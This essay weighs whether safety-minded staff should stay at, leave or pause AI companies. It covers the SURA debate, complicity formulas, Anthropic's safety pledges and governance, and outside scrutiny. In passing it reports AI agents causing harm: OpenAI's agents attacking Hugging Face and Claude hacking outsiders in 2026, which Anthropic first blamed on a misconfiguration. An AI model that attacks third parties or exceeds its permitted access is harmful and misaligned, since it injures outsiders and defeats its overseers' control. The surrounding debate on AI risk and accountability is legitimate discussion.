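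Another safeguard is to set the conditions in advance. In the 1995 experiment, people who read the file before learning which side they were on were less biased. A company already knows its side, but it can set a standard before it knows whether it will meet it. Anthropic's original promise to pause was such a standard, but the company alone judged whether its reasons for rewriting it were good enough. A condition protects better against bias if any change needs the agreement of somebody who gains nothing from it. At the very least, a company could say beforehand what evidence would convince it that a rival was willing to slow down, so that it can't raise the requirement once the rival meets it.

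The easiest test is to ask whether one would accept the same argument from a rival. An Anthropic employee who doubts Musk's argument for xAI, that a truth-seeking AI would want to preserve humanity, should work out why. If she thinks a new competitor only makes everybody hurry, the same objection applies to Anthropic's founding in 2021. If she thinks Musk overrates how careful his company is, she should ask what he would say about hers. She might answer that Anthropic really is more careful, and she may be right, since companies do differ. But because Musk can be just as confident about his own company's good intentions, she has to rely on evidence that somebody at xAI would also have to accept, such as test results, incident records or the verdicts of outside reviewers.

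## Should people inside AI companies stay, leave or stop work?

Joe Benton, a researcher on Anthropic's safety team, left the company at the end of August 2026, and Jacob Coxon, another researcher there, resigned on 8 September. By November, writers who agreed that advanced AI could kill everyone were publicly arguing about whether others at AI companies should quit too.

Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that they cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt"; sceptics often suspect AI companies of talking up the danger to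 make their products seem powerful.

Benton published his reasons three days after Coxon resigned. He blamed Anthropic less than competition, which he thinks pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He said many safety researchers felt trapped, because "less conscientious people" would replace them if they stopped, and they might contribute to enormous harm if they carried on. He answered that "this is technology that we are choosing to build" and that people can choose differently.

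He did not tell his former colleagues to quit or ask the companies to stop. He thought that even holding AI progress at its current pace could be a win. He wanted companies to disclose how close they are to AI that improves itself, to report near-misses as well as accidents, and to let independent assessors check them against minimum standards. He joined METR partly to show that such checks are possible, so he was still trying to steer the industry after he left.

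### Alexander's case for staying

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who has written about the dangers of AI for many years, thought that too many people were now drawing a stronger conclusion. On 31 October he published "Against SURA" on the forum LessWrong. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and he applies it to the idea that this is the only ethical course, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes the definition, which has three planks. Each concerns people, companies or countries that are "alignment-pilled", meaning convinced that it is vital and difficult to make AI do what people want:

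- Such companies must stop, whether or not they expect the race to go on without them.
- Their alignment-pilled employees should quit, whether they work on making models safer or more capable, and even if they think their company is better than its competitors.
- Such countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect others, such as China, to carry on.

Alexander's first choice is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies work out among themselves. He calls plans for a global pause "Plan A" and groups everything else as "Plan C". Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises how Plan C would go. The careful companies first widen their lead as much as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and put all their effort into making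 one system safe, then release it just before the others catch up.

Alexander argues that Plan A will probably fail, so much of humanity's chance of surviving depends on carrying out Plan C well. That requires companies whose staff understand the danger, whereas Plan A requires things such as public concern, well-informed politicians and technology for verifying that everyone has paused. A step that helps one plan can therefore hurt the other. If everyone who worried about AI quit, the companies would still exist, but fewer people inside them would want to use a lead over competitors to work on safety.

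According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only if you believe some combination of four things: making AI safe is close to hopeless, at least during a race; racing is evil in itself; racing uses up valuable time; and resignations help bring about a pause. He also suspects that SURA makes even Plan A less likely.

### Whether building it is wrong in itself

Mowshowitz replied on 2 November with what he considers the obvious default: "If you are helping build something that might kill everyone, maybe stop doing that." He is not a deontologist, but he thinks building such a thing looks evil by a deontologist's standards. He allows that someone might have a reason to continue, but it would have to be a very good one, and the person doing the building would have to supply it.

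Alexander thinks people who quit should have to show that quitting will help, while Mowshowitz thinks the burden of proof is on people who build to show that building will. Mowshowitz has the stronger position, because builders impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. But Alexander argues that humanity's chances would be worse without careful people in the companies, and putting the burden of proof on him doesn't show that he is wrong.

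Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause probably won't happen and that Plan C matters, and he calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he denies that resignations would necessarily hurt Plan C. He says extreme versions of SURA could hurt it, but he expects reasonable versions to help even Plan C, though he is not certain.

Whether resignations help depends on the size of their effects, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a global pause, and that humanity's chance of surviving is 95 per cent with a pause and 70 per cent without one. The overall chance of survival is then 72.5 per cent. If a wave of resignations raises the chance of a pause to 15 per cent, but leaves the companies with so few careful staff that the chance of surviving without a pause falls to 60 per cent, the overall chance drops to about 65 per cent, and Alexander is right. But if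 the resignations lower the chance of surviving without a pause by only one point, to 69 per cent, the overall chance rises slightly, to 72.9 per cent. A few well-publicised departures could therefore do good even if a mass departure would do harm.

### A pause that can end

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving 2026), published on 3 November, describes a company that pauses alone and resumes if others do not follow. The company would announce that it had stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps also its smaller experiments on capabilities. It would first define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everybody, and later adapt it with other companies and governments. It would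 move staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them.

This answers much of Alexander's case, because the careful people would still be inside the company, the company would still be earning money, and it would have a plan in case the race continued.

A developer that keeps the right to resume also needs less confidence that its rivals will follow. Suppose it thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if everyone races, 2 per cent if everyone stops, and 25 per cent if it stops for good and its rivals carry on. Stopping for good then lowers the danger only if there is more than about a 22 per cent chance that the rivals will follow. If the developer can resume after a few months, a failed pause adds much less risk. If it adds only half a percentage point, a 3 per cent chance that the rivals will follow is enough.

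Governments have paused nuclear tests without waiting for their rivals to agree. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests, though they had been negotiating for years. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. The Soviet Union kept its existing weapons during the pause, just as an AI company that stopped training new models would keep its existing ones.

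Irving also disputes that it would be simpler to get companies to promise to pause *if* others do. A company that makes this promise has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals intend, which he doubts companies tend to do. A company that stops first gives its rivals something definite to respond to.

The same ambiguity returns at the end of Irving's pause, however, when someone has to decide whether the others have followed. Managers who are losing customers will be quick to conclude that the others haven't. The company could guard against this by announcing at the start how long it will wait and what would count as following. Anthropic's six-week delay in November did not test Irving's idea, because it concerned the release of one model and Anthropic did not say it had stopped capabilities research.

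### A rule that every side can use

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected on 28 November that Plan C is the sort of plan anyone could adopt. He compares it with a post by an American technology entrepreneur, which he finds domineering and jingoistic. Alexander's version is much wiser in tone, but Buterin thinks the argument is the same in both, namely that AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we should build it before the bad guys do.

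Buterin judges Plan C by a principle he says he learned partly from Alexander: treat others in ways that would make the world better if everybody did the same. In an older essay, Alexander had distinguished methods that work better for people who are right, such as logical debate, from methods that work equally well for everyone, such as violence. Racing for a lead is plainly of the second kind, since engineers at a Chinese company who distrusted their American counterparts could adopt Plan C unchanged. Buterin suspects that in the average conflict both sides have good reason to believe they are right, and that each is leading the world to ruin if it shows the other no mercy.

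Alexander answered that he supports bargains that benefit both sides, so a mutual pause is his first choice. But if people try their hardest to reach one and fail, he doesn't think the next step should be to press the better side to surrender.

A rule can be useful even when both sides can invoke it. Both people in a fight can plead self-defence, but witnesses can often say who struck first. Plan C has no equivalent of those witnesses. No company has to accept anyone else's judgement about whether it is one of the careful ones, so in practice a company following the rule will race if it trusts itself. Buterin's objection is therefore strongest against companies that make no effort to let outsiders check them, and weaker against a company that would accept an outside judgement that it was not careful enough.

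### Voters, soldiers and a second doomsday device

In the same reply, Alexander offered four comparisons for staying in a flawed company and admitted that none was perfect. Ben Pace, a longtime writer on LessWrong, answered with his own in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), published on 3 December. He imagined cases in which a second group copies a dangerous project to get there first. The two sets of comparisons differ more about where the danger comes from than about morality.

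| Comparison | Who has to choose | Who creates the danger | Whether the lesser evil adds to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting for the less bad party (Alexander) | A voter | Both parties | Hardly, because one of them will win anyway |
| Fighting for Ukraine (Alexander) | A soldier or arms maker | The invader | Not much, because its army mainly threatens the invader |
| Keeping nuclear arms (Alexander) | A government | Every nuclear state | Yes, though its arms may also deter others |
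| Staying on Twitter (Alexander) | A user | The site and its worst users | A little, by making the site worth visiting |
| A militia that plans a coup before the drug cartels can stage theirs (Pace) | The government of Mexico | Both armed groups | Yes, it plans a coup too |
| A country that threatens extinction before its rival can (Pace) | A stronger country | Both countries | Yes, its stockpile could also end humanity |
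| A deadly social network built to beat another one (Pace) | A possible user | Both networks | Yes, it kills people too |
| A second doomsday device (Pace) | An employee | Both companies | Yes, it builds another device |

Voting is the least helpful of Alexander's comparisons. A vote for the less bad candidate only helps decide who fills an existing office, whereas a new AI company adds another source of danger and may make existing companies move faster.

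The comparison with Ukraine explains why Alexander finds SURA so objectionable, since hardly anyone would ask Ukrainian soldiers to desert because war is evil. But Ukraine did not choose the war, and its weapons are unlikely to kill the Ukrainians they protect. If the only weapon its engineers could build had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone on both sides, some of them might reasonably refuse to work on it. Others might reasonably continue if the invader were building the same weapon more carelessly, so even the corrected comparison doesn't settle whether the engineers should stop work.

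Nuclear arms are a closer comparison, because every country that has them adds to the danger. But an arsenal can deter an attack, whereas training a powerful model doesn't deter a rival from training one and may well encourage it. Alexander is probably right that no country should give up all its weapons while its enemies keep theirs, but Irving's proposal is more like a halt to testing.

Two of Pace's four comparisons have a different weakness, because they put the reader in charge of a government powerful enough to stop both groups. The Mexican government should arrest the second militia as well as the cartels, and Alexander would agree, since he wants governments to stop everyone. He disagrees about what people should do if the government won't act. A citizen who knew nobody would stop the cartels might consider joining the second militia, and Pace's story doesn't address whether he should.

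Pace's story about a doomsday device is the closest analogy to an employee's situation. A company that used to work on AI safety starts building a doomsday device like its competitor's, on the grounds that its people are more upstanding and "slightly smarter about safety". Pace asks whether its staff should stay, or quit and condemn it. On those facts they should quit. But Pace doesn't say whether the second device would make the first less likely to go off, which is the company's whole defence, and by writing "slightly" he assumes that the difference between the companies is small. An employee who thinks her company is much safer than its rivals can fairly say that Pace has left out her reason for staying, though she still needs evidence that she is right.

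### What each person can stop

SURA's second plank treats everyone at a company alike, though people who make models more capable are in a very different position from people who make them safer.

A capabilities researcher directly speeds up the race. Alexander's Plan C gives her a reason to stay, because the careful companies need a lead and her work creates it. Her case for staying depends almost entirely on whether that lead will be long enough to be useful. If it will be less than a month, as CA23 expects of Anthropic, she is speeding up the race for very little benefit. Instead of resigning or staying in her current role, she can ask to move to safety research or ordinary products, as Irving suggests for a whole company. If her managers refuse, she learns something about how much they value safety.

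Mowshowitz's rule about "helping build" applies less clearly to a safety researcher. If she studies how to detect a model that deceives its developers, the company could have built that model without her. But some safety work makes models easier to sell. Constitutional AI makes Claude less harmful, and it is also part of how Anthropic trains a product that people will pay for. Alexander is right to object to telling every safety researcher to quit, because the builders would remain without them. A safety researcher can still ask whether her findings have ever changed what the company did. If they never have, her presence may do more for the company's reputation than for safety. Benton's move shows that she could leave the company and continue the work.

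A chief executive who simply resigned might achieve little, because the board would appoint a successor. Her more important choice is whether the company stops, which only she can decide. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of deliberately slowing automated AI research. Dario Amodei and the chief scientist of OpenAI both signed it. This is a weaker request than urging the government to slow the pace of AI, which is how ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described it.

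They also wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Gao can't stop OpenAI, so he was describing what other people are willing to do. Amodei is one of the actors, so the same remark from him would also describe his own willingness. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government gets involved. A chief executive could start on this without anyone's permission and without stopping work first.

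### Why the threat of leaving matters

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. He thought voice works better when exit is a real possibility. A manager can listen to a complaint and do nothing, but he has a reason to act if he believes that the person complaining will otherwise leave and that the company would miss her.

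But people who leave too readily also weaken voice. Hirschman observed that those who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they are often the ones who would have complained most effectively. This is Alexander's worry in general terms. Hirschman thought loyalty helps because it keeps such people in the organisation long enough to argue, provided they might still leave.

Colleagues can come to take for granted a dissenter who will never leave. Hirschman used an account of Lyndon Johnson's administration, in which people who doubted the Vietnam War became the administration's official dissenters. George Ball, who opposed escalation, could play devil's advocate at meetings. He had the satisfaction of speaking up and his colleagues could feel that they had heard the other side, while the war went on. A safety team could end up in the same role, especially if everyone knows in advance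 what it will say and that nobody on it will resign.

Safety staff may have the best-informed objections but the least power to press them. A company that sees them as a source of delay might be glad to lose them, so their threat to leave is weak unless their departure would embarrass the company. Capabilities researchers are harder to spare. When most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023, they got Sam Altman back within a week. They wanted to restore a chief executive, not slow development, but their threat worked quickly. A capabilities researcher who stays because she wants the company to be careful should probably say what would make her leave.

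Hirschman also pointed out that people can't fully leave some things. Parents who take their children out of a bad state school still live among people who went there. A researcher who leaves an AI company still lives in a world that its models affect, so leaving quietly ends her own involvement but solves little else. In such cases, he thought, exit meant resigning in protest and fighting the organisation from outside. Coxon could do this, but Joseph Rotblat couldn't, because Los Alamos forbade him to explain why he left.

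Mowshowitz thinks people who quit while raising the alarm obviously have an effect. Coxon's resignation partly supports him. Soon afterwards, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I*, Yglesias (2026) admits that he thought little of the resignation at first because he had followed the subject for years. It then became a huge national story, which he connects to the Hugging Face breach. Earlier resignations over safety at both companies reached far fewer readers, so a researcher who hopes to raise awareness by leaving has to allow for luck and timing. The tenth such resignation will probably also attract less attention than the first.

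### Organising without resigning

Staff can also speak up together. In 2024, The Spokesman-Review reported, 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the companies to be more open and to tolerate criticism. The July 2026 statement had about 90 times as many signatures. This is a large change in what people feel able to say at work, but the signature counts exaggerate it, because Anthropic endorsed the later statement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Signing a request that your chief executive has signed takes less courage than criticising him, and puts no pressure on him.

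Staff at Google DeepMind are putting pressure on their managers through two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. On 12 November 2026 the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support among DeepMind staff for a legally binding ballot. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which drew on a WIRED report, roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles would qualify. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union said that management had treated earlier talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". The company replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to staff who wanted a union and staff who didn't.

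The campaign began largely over the Israeli military's use of the company's technology in Gaza. Two supporters interviewed in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) said the group wants the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, particularly technology that would let armies automate killing or governments spy on people. According to Steinhorn, the union would represent 1,200 staff. Google has also agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, but only after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

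George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's thought experiment, had to choose between a job in a weapons laboratory and no job. A right to refuse would let DeepMind's staff turn down military work and keep their jobs. It wouldn't stop that work unless many people used the right, because the company could give the work to somebody else.

Workers may also organise because threatening to quit has become less effective. JS Tan, a technology worker and organiser whom Blanc (2026) interviewed in *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?*, says that before 2022 technology workers could easily leave for another job, so employers gave them perks and often lived up to their values. Then interest rates rose, employers became less generous, and some singled out AI ethics teams for layoffs. Leading AI researchers are still in great demand, but most people at AI companies are not leading researchers, and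 they may have more leverage through a union than by threatening to resign.

The DeepMind campaign is mainly about how governments use AI, and far less about whether anyone can control it. A similar agreement could let a researcher decline to train a more capable model when she thinks the precautions are inadequate. A company in a race would find that much harder to concede than a right to refuse military contracts, because its business depends on training more capable models.

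## What do those who join still answer for?

A researcher who stays at an AI company for good reasons still contributes to what the company does. So do the colleague who trains its models and the founder who hired them both, but they don't all contribute equally.

### Degrees of complicity

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin proposed a way to compare such people in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). One of their main cases is the Rwandan refugee camps of 1994, where men who had carried out the genocide took control and lived off the aid. Lepora and Goodin think that an aid worker there could be complicit in a grave wrong and still be right to stay. The blame they try to measure is therefore *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against a person but other considerations can outweigh it.

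Their formula for this blame is

(RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

- BF, the badness factor, is how bad the main wrong is.
- RF, the responsibility factor, is how freely the person contributes and how much she knows, or should know, about her contribution and about the wrong.
- CF, the contribution factor, is how much her contribution matters causally, including how essential it is and whether she could reverse it.
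- SP is how far she shares the main wrongdoer's purpose.

Using the formula requires saying what the main wrong is. If it is killing everyone, then nobody at an AI company shares the purpose, and SP is zero for all of them. A fairer description is that several companies are racing, without the public's agreement, to build systems that could kill everyone. Each company answers for its own part in that race, however many rivals it has. Strictly speaking, a founder is a principal in what her own company does, so she is complicit only in the race as a whole.

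The scores below are invented and run from zero to one. BF is 0.8 for all three people. RF is also the same for all three, because each can resign and has read the warnings.

| | RF | CF | SP | RF × BF × CF | RF × SP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 1.04 |
| Capabilities researcher | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Safety researcher | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

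Suppose the company could replace the capabilities researcher within a month. Her contribution would then be less essential, and CF might fall from 0.2 to 0.05. Her total would fall only from 0.59 to 0.49, because the other factors would not change. The race is as dangerous as before, she still takes part freely and knowingly, and she still wants her company to build the most capable model. Even if CF fell to zero, she would score 0.45. Lepora and Goodin would not set CF to zero merely because someone else was available, because they count a contribution if it would have been essential in some reasonably likely course of events.

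The philosopher Christopher Kutz goes further in *Complicity* (2000), with the example of the Dresden firestorm of February 1945. So many aircraft bombed the city that probably no single airman made any difference to the firestorm, but Kutz holds each of them accountable because each intentionally took part in what they did together. On his view, the replaceability argument misses the point because it concerns only effects, while accountability can rest on participation.

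People who steer from inside are also tempted to apply the replaceability argument selectively. A researcher may say that someone else would have done the harmful part of her job, and then claim full credit for the good part. Both claims can be true, for instance if many people could write her code but few would raise her objections in a meeting. But she needs evidence for each. If she is hard to replace, she also contributes more to whatever the company sells.

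Oddly, the badness of the wrong does not affect the formula's second term. An enthusiastic accomplice to shoplifting might score one for everything except BF, at 0.01, for a total of 1.01. A reluctant clerk who knowingly does half the paperwork for a massacre, with BF and RF at one, CF at 0.5 and SP at zero, would score only 0.5. Somebody could avoid this result by giving lower SP scores for minor wrongs, but then the total would depend more on the scorer's judgment and less on the formula. The formula is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement.

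As a checklist, it does explain why the three people need justifications of different strengths. A modest amount of useful safety work could outweigh the safety researcher's share of blame. The founder has to show that her company does a great deal of good, and the capabilities researcher has to show the same with no safety research of her own to point to.

### Candour about the wrong

Even when the good outweighs the blame, there may be a moral remainder, a wrong that the good does not cancel. If there is, a founder still owes it to people to be candid about the wrong, accept outside scrutiny, make amends, be ready to be judged, and work to end the need for the lesser evil. A junior employee owes much less, roughly in proportion to her part.

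AI companies are unusually open about danger. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026), based on conversations with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months, reports that they were increasingly frightened and that the companies were going "full speed ahead" while practically begging for regulation or a global pause.

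But the leaders of an AI company can admit that the technology is dangerous without admitting to a wrong. They rarely say directly that their company is adding to the danger and that the public never agreed to it. Amodei's remark that being ahead accelerates the field comes closest. Nate Soares, who posts on LessWrong as So8res and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complains that Amodei is less frank in front of large audiences. In September the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei instead insisted that Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, was not mainly worried about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately. Amodei has written at length about the danger, so he is hardly hiding it, but far more people watch television than read his essays.

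The most prominent accusation of dishonesty came in *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It says Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good.

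The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised the statement, according to Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026). The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians, and the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe. They also include Soares; Geoffrey Irving, who proposed the pause that ends if others do not follow; Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible; and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's rival xAI.

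The range of signatories shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but not that they share a reason for it. Verdon can't be objecting to speed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said they disagreed about almost everything but all saw the danger of a company that convinces itself "its own dominance is the greater good".

Several moral philosophers signed too, including Kutz, Jeff McMahan, Peter Railton, R. Jay Wallace and Niko Kolodny. McMahan has spent much of his career on people who take part in dangerous collective projects, and is known for arguing that soldiers who fight in an unjust war do wrong even when they obey the laws of war. The philosophers' signatures carry some weight on whether an appeal to the greater good can justify what Anthropic does, but much less on how much safer or faster the company is than its rivals.

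The charges vary in strength. The word "quietly" is unfair to the most important change, since Anthropic announced in February that it was dropping its promise to pause alone and published a long explanation. The conclusion that Anthropic is not a safe AI company depends on what "safe" means. If it means that the company's work carries no risk of catastrophe, then no frontier developer is safe, and Anthropic would agree. If it means that Anthropic is no safer than its rivals, the index by the Future of Life Institute, whose chair and president both signed, is evidence against that.

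The charge about branding is the strongest. Anthropic raises money, recruits staff and influences politicians partly by saying it is the careful company, so it owes people a more exact account of how careful it is than a company that makes no such claim. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes its subject as the gap between that image and the company's conduct. The Future of Life Institute mentions a leaked 2023 presentation in which Anthropic told investors about a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". That same year, Anthropic's *Core views* warned that using AI in AI research could make catastrophe more likely. The two documents don't contradict each other, but someone who read only one would have a very incomplete picture.

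If critics criticize Anthropic most harshly, the company that claims to be careful, its rivals may learn to promise less, because a developer that promises nothing can't break a promise. The statement does say that the rivals are racing too, but its conclusion names only Anthropic.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought to show that it is "possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially", and that it remained true to its vision. This restates the race-to-the-top argument without answering the charges. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". That might be true even of a careful company, if it reaches the most powerful systems first. Mowshowitz, who praises Anthropic for taking bold stands at substantial cost, thinks a company can be the best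 of the alternatives and still fall short of what is needed.

### Outside scrutiny and the authority to decide

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, argued in *Political Ethics and Public Office* (1987) that democracy changes the problem of dirty hands. If citizens have approved a terrible act, the leader who carries it out is no guiltier than they are. If he acts without asking them, he commits a second wrong by taking the decision away from the people he acts for.

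Thompson considered how citizens could still have a say in decisions that need secrecy. They can debate a general kind of act in advance without knowing when officials will use it. A smaller body, such as a committee of legislators, can approve a particular act on their behalf. Citizens can also review an act afterwards, though that may be too late to undo the harm. Later review is useless if the harm is extinction, so AI companies need approval before they act.

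William Saunders, who worked for three years on OpenAI teams preparing for AI more capable than people, reached a similar conclusion. He resigned in 2024 and that year published *Principles for the AGI Race*, in which he imagines himself as a physicist on the Manhattan Project and asks what rules would have protected him from his own mistakes. One rule is to seek the broadest legitimate authority possible. At the very least, he argues, people with no money or power at stake should help make any decision that might cause a disaster. He doubts that even well-meaning developers can judge such a decision alone, because someone who has spent years trying to make a system safe will find it hard to think critically about how it could fail.

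Saunders also says that nobody should impose a significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence that it does more good than harm. He thinks benefits of 1.1 times the harm would not be enough, but 10 times might be if the developer is confident that its estimates aren't wrong by a factor of 10. He says the evidence should include an independent review. He ranks kinds of evidence from a mathematical proof, which he considers impossible for AI, down to "vibes", meaning that people have tried the system and think it is probably fine. A safety argument that outsiders have never examined ranks near the bottom.

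OpenAI met some of these standards while Saunders was there. The first draft of its framework for dangerous capabilities did not say whether it would release a system in the "Critical" category, which included AI that could help someone create a biological weapon capable of killing millions. A senior executive wondered whether the company might sometimes want to release one. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI committed itself not to release models with High or Critical risk unless it could first reduce the risk. Saunders credits the company for this. But the chief executive could still overrule the safety group that advised him, and the framework did not make clear whether anyone outside the company would be involved.

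The agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign finally destroyed his trust. If they criticised the company, they could lose shares worth millions of dollars. OpenAI withdrew this threat only after it became public. An organisation that silences the people who leave it can't claim to accept scrutiny, whatever policies it publishes. Saunders points out that OpenAI could have dismissed a dissenting safety adviser and then kept them from warning the government.

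Anthropic fell short of its reputation in 2024 by Saunders's standards, and OpenAI did worse. California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have created the Frontier Model Division, a government office with expertise in advanced AI. The office would only have advised the state's attorney general and could not have fined anyone. Anthropic persuaded legislators to remove it, arguing that its mandate was too vague and might harm smaller developers. Saunders thinks a responsible company would have proposed a better office. He saw some sign of good faith in Anthropic's later view that the amended bill was a feasible burden. He says OpenAI resorted to fear-mongering and never named a specific fault in the bill. The governor vetoed SB 1047.

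By 2026 Anthropic was letting METR's staff read internal records, which went well beyond what most developers allowed, but METR can only report what it finds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can each train their next model without approval from anyone outside the company. All three have moved some way towards outside scrutiny, but hardly at all towards the kind of authority that Thompson and Saunders have in mind.

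### Repair and the founders' pledges

A company can make amends most easily when it can identify the people it has harmed. When Claude hacked outsiders in 2026, Anthropic owed them an accurate explanation and the cost of putting things right. OpenAI owes Hugging Face the same. Anthropic's first account, which blamed a misconfiguration, was not accurate enough.

Everyone else has so far lost nothing they could point to, but they have been living with a risk. A company can partly compensate them in advance by sharing its gains and by funding work that protects people from its rivals' systems as well as its own, such as published research and defences against cyberattacks.

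Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, as Fortune reported when the company filed to go public in October 2026. The pledge is a very large sacrifice by ordinary standards, and few founders of other AI companies have promised as much. It is evidence that money isn't their only motive.

The pledge is weak as a way of making amends, though, because the founders decide who receives the money, so people at risk from AI have no claim on it, and because a gift to a good cause is not an apology. Walzer objected that Weber's suffering leader decides for himself how much he must suffer, and the same objection could be made against a founder who chooses both the size of the gift and its recipients.

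The pledge also removes less self-serving bias than it seems to. Someone whose shares are worth $10 billion would still keep $2 billion. The $8 billion she would give away is a further reason to want the company to grow, because a higher share price would let her do more good, such as buying more malaria nets. That motive can bias her judgment too. Saunders's rule about including people without a conflict of interest therefore still applies to founders who plan to keep very little.

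### Who could judge them

Walzer wanted the community to have some say in the penalty that politicians face, and the philosopher Stephen de Wijze asked how this could work in *Punishing 'Dirty Hands'* (2012). He thinks that punishing people with dirty hands can be appropriate, but sees that the usual reasons for punishment fit them badly. Punishing someone to deter others makes little sense if others ought to do the same in her place. It is hard to argue that she deserves punishment when she chose correctly. And if punishment is meant to convey that she should not have done it, the message is false.

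One answer is to penalize people without condemning them, as the law sometimes does. Someone who demolishes a building with explosives may have to pay for damage to the neighbours even if he took every precaution and the building had to come down. Having to pay doesn't imply that he should have left it standing. A similar rule for AI developers would make them pay for the harm their models cause without requiring anyone to prove carelessness. This would suit cases of dirty hands well, since a careful company could pay without admitting that it was wrong to build the model.

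But such a rule works only for harms that leave somebody to sue and a company able to pay. In 2024 Anthropic defended a liability-based approach partly by arguing that it would appeal to sceptics, who could choose, at their own peril, not to guard against risks they didn't believe in. Saunders answered that others would be in peril too. He expects the first AI catastrophe to come from somebody who miscalculated a risk or didn't believe in it, and the threat of a lawsuit would not have made that person more careful.

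For the largest risks, then, being ready to be judged has to mean that somebody could remove the people in charge before the harm happens. According to Fortune's report on Anthropic's stock-market filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors, and its trustees may not directly own shares in the company. On almost everything else, a single share that the co-founders hold through a joint company carries 50.1 per cent of the vote. They keep that vote when they give their shares away, and lose it only if the joint company has fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders have almost no control.

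There is a good argument for this. Investors mostly want a company to grow, so a chief executive they could dismiss would find it harder to delay a model or turn down a contract. The trustees have no shares to protect, which is the kind of independence Saunders asks for. Directors they elect could presumably replace the chief executive. The arrangement is not unusual for the industry either. Founders hold a majority of the votes at both Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and neither company has a comparable trust.

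Critics doubt that the trust would use its power. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes two people who spoke to The Verge. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute noted that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day decisions, and a former Anthropic employee doubted that the trust had "any meaningful power". Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, said that the trust and the founders together hold the real power, which leaves everyone else to decide whether to trust them with society's interests.

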